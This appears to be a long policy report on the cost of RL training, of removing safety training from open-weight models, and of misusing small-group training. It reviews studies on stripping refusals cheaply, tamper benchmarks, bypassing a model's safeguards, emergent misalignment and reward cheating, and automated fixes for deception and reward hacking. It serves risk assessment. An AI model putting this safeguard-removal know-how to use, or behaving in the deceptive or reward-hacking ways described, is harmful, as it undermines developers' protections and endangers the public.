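| Case | Methods gain per year | Price of computing | Cost in October 2029 | Cost in October 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising rents | 1.5× | Rises 35% a year | $200,000 | $180,000 |
| Flat rents | 1.5× | Unchanged | $81,000 | $54,000 |
| Fast progress | 3× | Falls 1.37-fold a year | $4,000 | $960 |

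The first two cases use the low estimate for methods. The rising-rents case also assumes that the early 2026 rise in one-year H100 contract prices repeats every year, which cancels most of the progress. In the fast case, hardware improves at close to the low end of Epoch AI's range for chip purchase prices, 36 to 66% a year. At Epoch AI's central estimate of 49%, the run would cost about $3,100 in 2029.

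### Why methods matter more than hardware

Combining each methods gain with each price trend gives these costs for October 2030:

| Price of computing | Methods gain of 1.5× | Methods gain of 3× |
|---|---|---|
| Rises 35% a year | $180,000 | $11,000 |
| Unchanged | $54,000 | $3,400 |
| Falls 1.37-fold a year | $15,000 | $960 |

Doubling the methods gain lowers the final cost 16-fold, while moving from the top row to the bottom lowers it 12-fold. The two inputs look almost equally important, but the top row is much less likely than the others. It assumes that the H100's rent rises 35% a year for four years, to about $9.10 an hour, while the cost of owning the newest chips would almost certainly be falling.

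Matsuoka's model estimates the full cost of moving a petabyte of data from a new chip's memory, the step that limits the speed of rollouts. That cost falls from 17.4 cents in 2026 to 7.2 cents in 2029 if memory prices return to normal, or to 9.3 cents with his inputs for a continuing shortage. The data moved per dollar therefore grows 1.34-fold a year in the first case and 1.23-fold in the second. If rents for the same work rose by 35% a year during the shortage, the ratio of rent to cost would grow 4.6-fold in three years. Profits on that scale would give other companies a strong reason to build data centres.

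A reasonable central forecast is that better methods cut the cost 2.5-fold each year and computing gets 1.2 times cheaper each year, a slightly slower decline than in Matsuoka's shortage case. Together, these cut the cost threefold a year, to about $10,000 in October 2029 and $3,400 in October 2030.

The true rate for methods has about an 80% chance of being between the low estimate of 1.5 and the high estimate of 5. A comparable range for the price of computing might run from a rise of 11% a year to a fall of a third a year. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the cost in 2030 has about an 80% chance of being between $250 and $46,000. Uncertainty about methods accounts for about 85% of the variance in that cost on a logarithmic scale.

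The errors may instead partly cancel. An AI boom would raise rents but also fund more research into better methods, while a slump would do the reverse. This is why the table's two mixed outcomes, $11,000 and $15,000, are close together.

The cost could also fall much faster than the central forecast. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the price of running models falls five- to tenfold each year, and at that rate the run would cost between $27 and $440 by 2030. That rate is too fast for a forecast that holds the starting model fixed, because part of the fall in price comes from replacing large models with small ones. But a group that can switch to a better open-weight model might see its costs fall at closer to that rate.

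### Matsuoka's forecast for the whole industry

In a scenario analysis published in July 2026, Matsuoka, of Japan's RIKEN Center for Computational Science, describes a widening gap between the cost of a frontier training run and the cost of matching the previous frontier by applying RL and distillation to open-weight models.

| Type of training | Cost in 2026 | Assumed yearly change | Cost in 2030 |
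|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier run, memory prices return to normal from 2028 | $1.5 billion | Compute grows 2.5-fold, cost per operation falls 25% | $18 billion |
| Frontier run, memory shortage lasts to 2030 | $1.5 billion | Compute grows 2.5-fold, cost per operation falls 10% | $38 billion |
| Matching the previous frontier | $40 million | Cost falls 40% | $5 million |

The projections follow directly from these assumptions. For example, $1.5 billion × (2.5 × 0.75)^4 is about $18.5 billion. The projected cost gap between leading and following grows from about 40-fold to between 3,600- and 7,400-fold. Matsuoka expects the most capable closed models to become luxury products, while cheap open models handle most routine work.

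The frontier projection assumes that growth slows. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. If costs kept rising at that rate, a $1.5 billion run would cost $225 billion by 2030, more than twice the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026, so some slowdown is likely. Matsuoka's 2.5-fold growth matches Epoch AI's estimate of growth in the total computing power of chips sold each quarter, so it would be consistent with the largest run taking a steady share of new chips.

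The figures for matching the previous frontier have weaker support. Matsuoka gives no source for the $40 million starting cost or the 40% yearly fall. MiniMax reported a cost of $534,700 for training M1 with RL, about 1/75 of that starting cost. Data, failed experiments and staff could explain the difference, but Matsuoka does not break down the $40 million.

His 40% yearly fall is equivalent to a 1.67-fold yearly gain, much slower than the threefold gain in the central forecast, which would reduce $40 million to about $490,000 by 2030. The two forecasts aren't directly comparable, because his tracks the cost of matching the previous frontier, which takes more work each year as models improve, while the central forecast tracks the cost of reaching a single fixed result.

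Matsuoka's follower also depends on other companies continuing to release strong open-weight models. If they stopped, existing models would remain available, but followers would have to cover a widening gap with their own training. Matsuoka gives a 12% probability to governments extending export controls to model weights, which could cut off followers in some countries from new models.

He writes that his conclusions mostly hold when he changes the inputs by 20%. If the cost falls by 32% a year instead of 40%, it reaches $8.6 million in 2030, and if it falls by 48% a year, it reaches $2.9 million. In either case a frontier run would cost thousands of times more, so the widening gap is a much safer prediction than the $5 million estimate.

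### What could break the trend

A glut of chips could make training cheap even if methods improve slowly. Matsuoka gives a 25% probability to a crash in which new memory factories open while demand is weakening. In his model, a paid-off B200 costs about 2.2 cents per petabyte to run in 2029, compared with 45 cents to rent an H100 in October 2026. At 2.2 cents, the $274,000 run would cost about $13,000 without any improvement in methods. If methods also improved 1.5-fold a year for three years, it would cost $4,000, the same as in the fast case. Renters would rarely get a price that low, because it leaves the owner no profit.

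Matsuoka gives a 20% probability to the opposite scenario, in which AI agents use up all the new capacity. In the most extreme version, the shortage lasts beyond 2030. The unsold servers that The Information reported in late November are early evidence against that scenario, but we can infer little about the rest of the decade from a surplus lasting a few weeks.

Longer tasks could keep RL expensive for groups that want more capable agents. Epoch AI argues that harder tasks often require more steps, and that more RL does not seem to let a model do much more in each step. If tokens per rollout doubled every year, the cost would fall 1.5-fold a year rather than threefold. The run would then cost $54,000 in 2030 instead of $3,400.

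The change from reasoning to agent work has already had this kind of effect. The median rollout in the *FlashNext-RL* software-engineering run had 11 times as many tokens as the median at the last step of Gnani.AI's reasoning run. If cost fell threefold each year, it would take more than two years to offset that difference.

Developers can reduce this risk by training models to reason more concisely, as Epoch AI notes that Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Faster generation also saves more when rollouts are longer, because generation takes up a larger share of each step. Halving the generation time three times makes a run 2.6 times cheaper if generation takes 70% of each step, but 4.7 times cheaper if it takes 90%. A group that only wants to reproduce an old result does not need longer tasks.

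Easy savings may run out. If the yearly gain from better methods fell steadily from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold over the four years, those methods would cut the compute about 14-fold instead of 39-fold, and the run would cost about $9,300 in 2030. According to Matsuoka, one technique is already near its limit, namely compressing the intermediate results a model stores while it writes. He assumes better techniques cut the memory traffic per token by 30% a year, and also tests a slowdown to 15%. After four years, the slower rate would leave 2.2 times as much traffic per token as the faster one.

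However, researchers were still finding large savings in 2026. *Skip What You Can Predict* (2026) introduces a method that needed at most a third of the usual rollout batches in its main RL runs, with the same data, rewards and optimizer. If generation made up 70% of a run's cost and the method cut only that part, to a third, the whole run would cost about 47% less. Developers who already skip uninformative prompts might save less.

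AI systems could also find new savings faster than people do. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained with RL to propose better ways of training language models. The model cost about $56,000, of which $40,100 paid for generating the data and $16,100 for the RL. On research tasks it had not trained on, its proposals brought an average gain of 17.06 by the paper's measure, compared with 6.15 for a $60,000 alternative that put examples in a model's prompt instead of training it.

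That is about a fifth of the run's $274,000 cost. A proposal that made such a run 21% cheaper would pay for the system the first time a developer used it. If the developer published the idea, everyone else could copy it. If AI research improved methods enough to cut the cost fivefold each year, while computing became 1.2 times cheaper each year, the run would cost about $210 in 2030. Testing proposals takes computing power, so a chip shortage would slow this research as well.

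### How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events) underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

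Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

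Forecasts over shorter periods have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the median forecast was 60% and the actual score was 72.6%. The largest error was on the hacking benchmark Cybench, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low.

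None of these forecasts was about the cost of RL. Better benchmark scores also came partly from larger budgets, so they do not show that a fixed result became cheaper faster than expected. But Todd's explanation for his own early errors applies here too. He was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new trend.

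The central forecast assumes that better methods cut costs by a factor of 2.5 a year, which is a similar compromise. Savings from particular methods suggest a factor of about 1.7 a year, while the comparison between PocketRL and earlier models suggests five to nine. If the faster rate turns out to be typical, the central forecast of the cost in 2030 is more than ten times too high.

Forecasters also underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Demand for their products is one reason chip rents rose, which makes training more expensive. A founder quoted in Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* recalled that "everyone asked us why" the cost of compute would ever go up.

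Past errors are therefore a reason to widen the range in both directions. Only three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within his own ranges. That is a small sample, but it suggests that even careful forecasters can be overconfident. Widening the range of $250 to $46,000 by a quarter on a logarithmic scale gives about $130 to $90,000 for October 2030. The rising-rents case, at $180,000, is outside that range but still possible.

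### What to watch by October 2027

The three cases predict different results within a year:

| Measure in October 2027 | Rising rents | Flat rents | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for the work an H100 does in an hour | $3.70 | $2.74 | $2.00 |
| GPU-hours for a result that took 100,000 | 67,000 | 67,000 | 33,000 |
| Cost of that result | $247,000 | $183,000 | $67,000 |

GPU-hours are the most useful of these measures, because methods account for most of the uncertainty. The best test would be for an independent group to repeat a well-documented run, such as the largest one in the ScaleRL study, with the best methods available in 2027. The group would have to use the same starting model and test problems.

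Chip rental prices are easier to follow, but more likely to mislead over a single year. The performance buyers got per dollar spent on chips grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. It then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips took over. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, could bring another jump, so the comparison should use the cheapest chip for the work, not only the H100.

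Futures contracts would show what traders expect GPU rents to be months ahead. The Information's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reports that the exchange operator CME Group had hoped to launch contracts as early as October 2026 but would not get US regulatory approval in time. Traders can already bet on rents in prediction markets, but the example Semafor gives covers only a few days ahead.

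Matsuoka's warning signs could help distinguish a lasting shortage from a glut. If the contract price of the memory used in AI chips rose again by more than 20% in a quarter, that would point to a shortage. If token use grew at an annual rate below about 1.7-fold for two quarters in a row while leading companies cut the prices of their best models, that would point to a glut.

Rollout lengths in newly published training runs for agents will show how much of the cost saving is lost to harder tasks. For AI-led research, the most informative result would be a large saving that an AI system found on a small model and other groups then reproduced on a much larger one.

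## How much does it cost to undo a model's safety training?

Undoing refusal training in an open-weight model of up to about 70 billion parameters costs a few dollars in computing, or nothing for anyone who downloads a copy that someone else has already altered. Researchers had brought the cost below $200 by 2023, before RL became a main way to train reasoning models, so cheaper RL can save little more money.

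### Why there is no single price

Circumvention cost is the money someone must spend to alter a safeguarded model until it gives useful help with the harm that the safeguard should prevent. A rough formula is:

circumvention cost = data + labour + (cost per attempt × number of attempts)

A model that stops refusing but gives wrong answers does not meet the definition, which requires useful help. Most published prices are for stopping refusals, which is easier. They equal the circumvention cost only if the model already has the knowledge or skill in question.

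Undoing a model's safety training need not cost more than training a new model from scratch. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that an attacker with enough compute always has this option, so no change to the weights can make recovery impossible. For the same reason, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) considers only attackers who spend much less than the original pretraining cost, which was more than $5 million for DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

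Below that limit, a safeguard becomes more likely to fail as the attacker's budget grows, with no sharp threshold. A larger budget pays for more attempts and more data, and the attacker can discard versions of the model that lost too much ability. A safeguard that holds against someone who spends $10 may therefore fail against someone who spends $100.

### The price since 2023

Meta invested heavily in safety training for Llama 2-Chat before releasing it in 2023. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) shows that one GPU and less than $200 were enough to undo that training. The original model refused 95% of 783 harmful requests, and the altered one refused 0.6%. Its score on a general knowledge test went from 62% to 63%, so the change caused no visible loss of ability.

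Other researchers found the same weakness at about the same time. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several of their studies, including one by Qi and colleagues in which even training on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards.

The price then fell quickly. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed the safety training from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 for less than 50 cents and from the 70-billion-parameter version for less than $2.50. He estimates that the computing needed fell from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024, and he expected a further two- to tenfold reduction in 2025.

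By 2026, removing a model's safeguards no longer required a rented GPU. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times investigation republished by the Irish Times, describes how the Financial Times used a free tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered dangerous questions that the original had refused.

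| Date | Model | Cost | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Under $200, including data | – | Lermen and colleagues |
| July 2024 | Llama 3 8B | Under $0.50, excluding data | 5 minutes | Volkov |
| July 2024 | Llama 3 70B | Under $2.50, excluding data | 45 minutes | Volkov |
| May 2026 | Llama 3.3 | No rented hardware | Under 10 minutes | The Irish Times |

The apparent 80-fold fall in cost between 2023 and 2024 is exaggerated, because the 2023 figure is a budget limit that includes making the training data, while Volkov reused data from earlier projects. Even so, computing had become a trivial part of the cost by 2024. If GPU rental prices tripled, Volkov's most expensive run would still cost less than $7.50.

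Most people who want an altered model do not have to pay even that, because they can download one that someone else has made. The creator of the tool that the Financial Times used told the newspaper that people had made more than 3,500 altered models with it, and that those models had 13 million downloads. These are his own figures, and download counts do not show how many people used the models or why. Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* counts 7,000 open-weight models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed.

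Closed models have been vulnerable too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers compromised the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents, using the company's own training service. OpenAI can at least change or withdraw that service.

There is much less evidence about the largest open-weight models. Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, writes in CTC Sentinel (2026) that researchers have removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. It is not publicly known whether refusals can also be removed from the newest models of that size or larger.

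A large model is still expensive to run after it has been altered. Based on Matsuoka's estimated ratio of chips to parameters, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters needs about 38 H100s to hold its weights. Renting them would cost roughly $110 an hour in late November 2026. Hadley calls this a logistical barrier that would disappear as soon as someone with enough hardware offered the altered model as an online service.

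### Testing 21 models

Each early study tested a few models with its own methods, so the results are hard to compare. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied the same tests to 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five of the models had extra defences against tampering.

The team altered each model in nine ways. Two imitated a developer who accidentally damages a model's safeguards while training it for a harmless purpose. Six were deliberate attempts to train the model to give harmful answers, and one interfered with the model's internal calculations while it was running. For each combination of model and method, an automated search tried 40 settings, for 7,560 trials in total.

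The search kept the version that gave the most harmful answers, as long as its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, had fallen by no more than 10% of its original value. This limit matters because an attacker wants a model that is both willing and able to help. Without the limit, the version of Qwen3-8B that scored as most harmful had dropped from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

Even with the limit, at least one method raised every model's harmfulness score above 0.74 on a 0-to-1 scale. Among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no extra defences, the worst-case scores were between 0.86 and 0.90.

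Larger models were no safer than smaller ones in a smaller set of tests with one of the methods. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B.

Training for harmless purposes also raised the scores, though by less. Microsoft (2026) advises ordinary developers to retest a model's safety whenever they adapt it.

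Hossain and colleagues do not report what an attack would cost. Volkov's run cost at most 50 cents. If each trial on an 8-billion-parameter model cost that much, a 40-trial search using one method would cost $20 and a search across all nine methods would cost $180, plus the cost of testing the results. A thorough search in 2026 might therefore cost about as much as Lermen and colleagues' single result did in 2023.

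### How the added defences performed

The extra defences made little difference. Hossain and colleagues tested five defended versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that other researchers had released. Two of them, CRL and TAR, showed partial improvements:

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MMLU-Pro before alteration | Worst-case harmfulness after alteration |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | About 45% | 0.88 |
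| CRL | About 45% | 0.87 |
| TAR | About 18% | 0.76 |

CRL mainly protected against accidental damage. TAR lowered the worst-case score, but the model had lost more than half its MMLU-Pro score before any attack. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but the model also got more questions wrong.

The team itself then applied seven defences to three models. Four of the defences changed the average score under deliberate attack by at most 0.04 on two of the models. Two others left the Llama models barely able to answer MMLU-Pro questions, yet attackers could still make those models comply with harmful requests.

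Some defences did help against a weaker attack, which used less training and less harmful data. When Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster for this attack, it cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every defence they tuned. Booster may therefore stop a careless attacker or limit accidental damage, but it adds little to the cost for someone willing to train a bit longer.

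### What the harmfulness score measures

The score comes from StrongREJECT, an existing test in which a judging model grades answers to harmful requests. The judge decides whether the model refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer was, each from 1 to 5:

score = (1 − refused) × (specificity + convincingness − 2) ÷ 8

A refusal counts as 1 in the formula, which makes the score 0. After deliberate alterations, the undefended 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 refused 10% of requests on average, with average ratings of 4.82 for specificity and 4.75 for convincingness. The formula gives 0.85 for these averages, which matches the model's reported average score.

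The formula does not measure whether an answer is correct, so a detailed, confident and wrong answer can score highly. MMLU-Pro only partly guards against this because it tests general knowledge rather than knowledge of the harmful subject. The score also does not measure whether the answer would help someone who already has a search engine.

The score also mixes willingness with ability, so a low score can make a weak model look safe. After being deliberately altered, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one averaged 0.84. They refused at similar rates, 12% and 10%, but the smaller model's answers were vaguer and less convincing.

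The results also depend on which model is the judge. With a second judge, the undefended Llama 3 averaged 0.76 instead of 0.85, and the released TAR version averaged 0.41. TAR therefore looks more effective with the second judge, but the model's lost ability is still a serious drawback.

Hossain and colleagues tested only defences that try to preserve refusals, so their results do not cover models that never learned the dangerous material, for example because the developer filtered the training data.

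### When does refusing less make a model dangerous?

A model that answers every request is not dangerous if it has nothing dangerous to tell. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, studied this at the research organisation FAR.AI by measuring knowledge and willingness separately:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on hazardous topics × share of dangerous requests answered

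The accuracy measurements used multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but test relevant knowledge. The safety gap is the increase in effective dangerous capability after someone removes the safeguards.

The Llama 3 models they tested had between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. On biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while altered ones answered up to 95%. Applying those two percentages to the smallest and largest models gives a rough idea of the gap:

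| Model | Accuracy | Capability at 5% compliance | Capability at 95% compliance | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 55% | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3, 405B | 85% | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The two models look almost equally safe with safeguards in place, but the larger one is considerably more capable once they are removed. The Qwen-2.5 models showed the same pattern, though two families are too few to establish a rule.

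The measure probably overstates what the smallest model can do, because each question has four possible answers and guessing alone would score 25%. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 30 points above that level and the largest scored 60 points above it, so the models differ more in knowledge than their safety gaps suggest.

There are other reasons to treat these figures as an imperfect proxy, as Dombrowski and colleagues do. A model that can pick the right answer from a list may be unable to write correct instructions. Multiplying the two figures also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on the harmless test questions. If it is less accurate, the result overstates its effective capability.

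Hadley's pilot study gives more direct evidence. It compared answers from 27 models, most of them with their normal safeguards, with what an automated web search could find. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive topics, 15 of the models gave at least one answer that went beyond the search results. Nine gave technically accurate operational information. This undermines the claim that models only repeat what is easy to find online, though the study did not test whether anyone could act on the information.

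The pilot also suggests that removing a model's safeguards matters less if the model already helps anyone who claims to be a researcher. Two deliberately altered models complied with 89% and 100% of harmful requests, but across all the models the full refusal rate was only 57%. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the stated purpose of the request was research rather than causing harm.

The danger of removing a model's refusals depends mostly on how much hazardous knowledge the model contains and how reliably it refused before. Spending a few dollars to remove them from a small model with little such knowledge may have no serious consequences, but spending the same amount on a highly capable model could expose knowledge that its developer spent millions of dollars creating.

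### What cheaper RL changes

RL can remove refusals as well as teach them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that an incremental stage of RL brought refusals by the company's open-weight gpt-oss model close to zero, with little loss of capability.

A fall in the price of RL saves an attacker little when another method already costs a few dollars. Suppose removing a model's refusals with RL costs $250 in 2026. If that cost falls by two-thirds each year, it will be about $3 in 2030, slightly more than Volkov's run on a 70-billion-parameter model cost in 2024.

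RL could still be worth using if it did less damage to the model. *Token Buncher* (2025) reports that RL undermined safety training more effectively than supervised fine-tuning and caused minimal loss of general performance. Dombrowski and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, a loss that their multiple-choice tests did not detect.

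However, they also tested a method that involves no training, and it had little effect on answer quality. Attackers may therefore not need RL to avoid lowering answer quality. Results may differ for larger models, which Hadley reports often perform worse once their refusals are removed.

RL might also reduce the amount of data an attacker needs, because they do not have to supply finished answers. An attacker who only wants to remove refusals would save little, since Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 on data and computing combined. The saving could be larger for someone who wants to teach a model a new skill.

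Skill has been a larger obstacle than computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, though highly motivated attackers remain a concern. At $100 an hour, an hour of an engineer's time costs 40 times as much as the computing for Volkov's most expensive run.

Free tools have already removed much of the need for technical skill to undo safety training in popular models. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that capable AI agents will reduce that need further by doing the engineering themselves. Cheaper RL may therefore affect refusals mainly by improving those agents, which could help people with little technical knowledge alter models that no ready-made tool supports.

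## What could a small group do with cheap reinforcement learning?

A group with $1,000 can already change how an open-weight model behaves. Teaching a model a dangerous new skill is harder, because the group also needs suitable tasks, a reliable way to score attempts, and a starting model that already succeeds some of the time. Meeting these needs is often a bigger obstacle than the price of computing. The price of computing is still the limit for long tasks on large open models, where a single training run can cost millions of dollars.

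### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss more dangerous

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong RL infrastructure, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the 120-billion-parameter version with OpenAI's own RL software, which means few outside groups could have done the job better.

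The team trained gpt-oss to browse the web while it worked on biology tasks, then compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on the other three tests. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In separate tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average.

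Most of the improvement in biology came from the browser and from the model no longer refusing, rather than from new biological skill. On one test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer.

For cybersecurity, the team trained another version on 264 hacking exercises. Its score on professional-level exercises rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Most failures came from weak general skills. The models misused tools, managed their time badly or abandoned promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in those skills, which may be why more hacking practice helped so little.

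The study is good evidence of what RL could add to a strong open model in mid-2025, but it may understate the danger. The training exercises included no real, previously unknown vulnerabilities, and the model had only basic tools. The team did not give rival open models the same training, so those models could have been more capable with it than their test scores suggest. OpenAI was also assessing a product it wanted to release.

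### How far behind are open models now?

Both gpt-oss and o3 are now old. On Epoch AI's general capabilities index, gpt-oss scores 140.8 and o3 scores 147.3. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached 148.2 in January 2026, and its successor reached 151.6 in April. Kimi K2.5's lead over o3 is well within the margin of error, and the index does not measure biology specifically. Still, a group that waited six months could download a model about as capable overall as o3.

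The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open models were about as good at hacking as closed models from four to seven months earlier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, July 2026). The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a newer open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

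Open models lag closed ones by somewhat less on general measures. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) takes each open model's score on a general index and finds when a public closed model first reached that score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete.

| Ability | Date | Open model | Lag behind closed models | Source |
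|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| General | 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | 177 days | Raschka |
| General | Since January 2026 | Leading open models | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | September 2026 | Leading open models | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Hacking | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months | AISI |
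| Hacking | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Mantell and Stewart |

A model can be only a few months behind in general and still be far behind on the hardest tasks. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when Moonshot released its weights. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on a simulated attack with 32 steps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models reached 28.5 on average. When the task was to turn known browser flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 did not gain full control in any of 41 cases, whereas the best models did so in 20 on average.

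Open models have become useful for hacking without extra training. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Safeguards may do little to prevent such use. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to bypass the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They wrote for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of earlier open models.

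An attacker with $1,000 might therefore gain more by running a recent open model than by training an older one. Companies compete to make models better at programming, which also makes them better at hacking. They have no similar reason to improve a model's understanding of weapons, so a group that wants a skill like that would gain less by waiting for newer models and would have to do the training itself.

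### Changing a model's values and conduct

Changing a model's disposition can take much less training than teaching it a skill. A model trained on a narrow set of bad examples can start to behave badly on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained models to write insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have since produced it with bad medical advice and even with unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. It has also appeared after RL in which a model learned to cheat on its reward. A group that designs its reward carelessly could therefore change a model's behavior without meaning to.

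Li and colleagues tested whether they could predict where the bad behaviour would appear. They trained models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and data. They then asked each model 822 questions that it could plausibly answer harmfully. For each question, they measured how closely the original model's internal activity resembled its activity on the training examples.

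The closer the resemblance, the more harmful the answers tended to be after training. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 after training, compared with −0.07 before. A correlation of −1 would mean that harmfulness always rose as distance fell. The same content caused significantly more misalignment when the training examples were requests for advice than when they were code to complete.

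These results suggest that a developer could partly predict which situations need testing after a training run. They count against the popular idea that the training switches on an evil personality that appears everywhere. The correlation is somewhat uncertain because a judging model scored the answers, and its scores correlated only moderately with human ratings, at about 0.6.

Developers can often avoid the effect by stopping training early. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found that it appeared late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning its task. Stopping early eliminated it while keeping an average of 93% of the task performance. With medical data, however, early stopping kept untruthful answers from spreading in only 67% of cases. Early stopping helps careful developers, but someone who wants a misaligned model has no reason to use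 it.

It is less clear how long such changes last. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as an easy path for bad actors, but notes that other researchers have found several ways to realign a model quickly. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the problem, so that it returns only in certain contexts. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions whether either the misalignment or the realignment is robust.

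These experiments therefore give good evidence that a small group can disrupt a model's behaviour, but much weaker evidence that it can give a model a particular set of values that holds in every situation. Cheaper RL probably makes little difference to the cost of disrupting behaviour, because most of the experiments used supervised fine-tuning on models small enough that the computing for each run probably cost tens of dollars at most. RL could matter more for instilling values, because it trains a model on its own behaviour across many situations, as long as the group can score that behaviour reliably.

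### Using cheap training to repair a model

The same low costs help people who want safer models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten faults in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included deception, flattery, reward hacking, invented claims and social bias. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing their results.

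Each method had about 30 minutes on one H200 to train the model. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions. Chen and colleagues measured progress on each test as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

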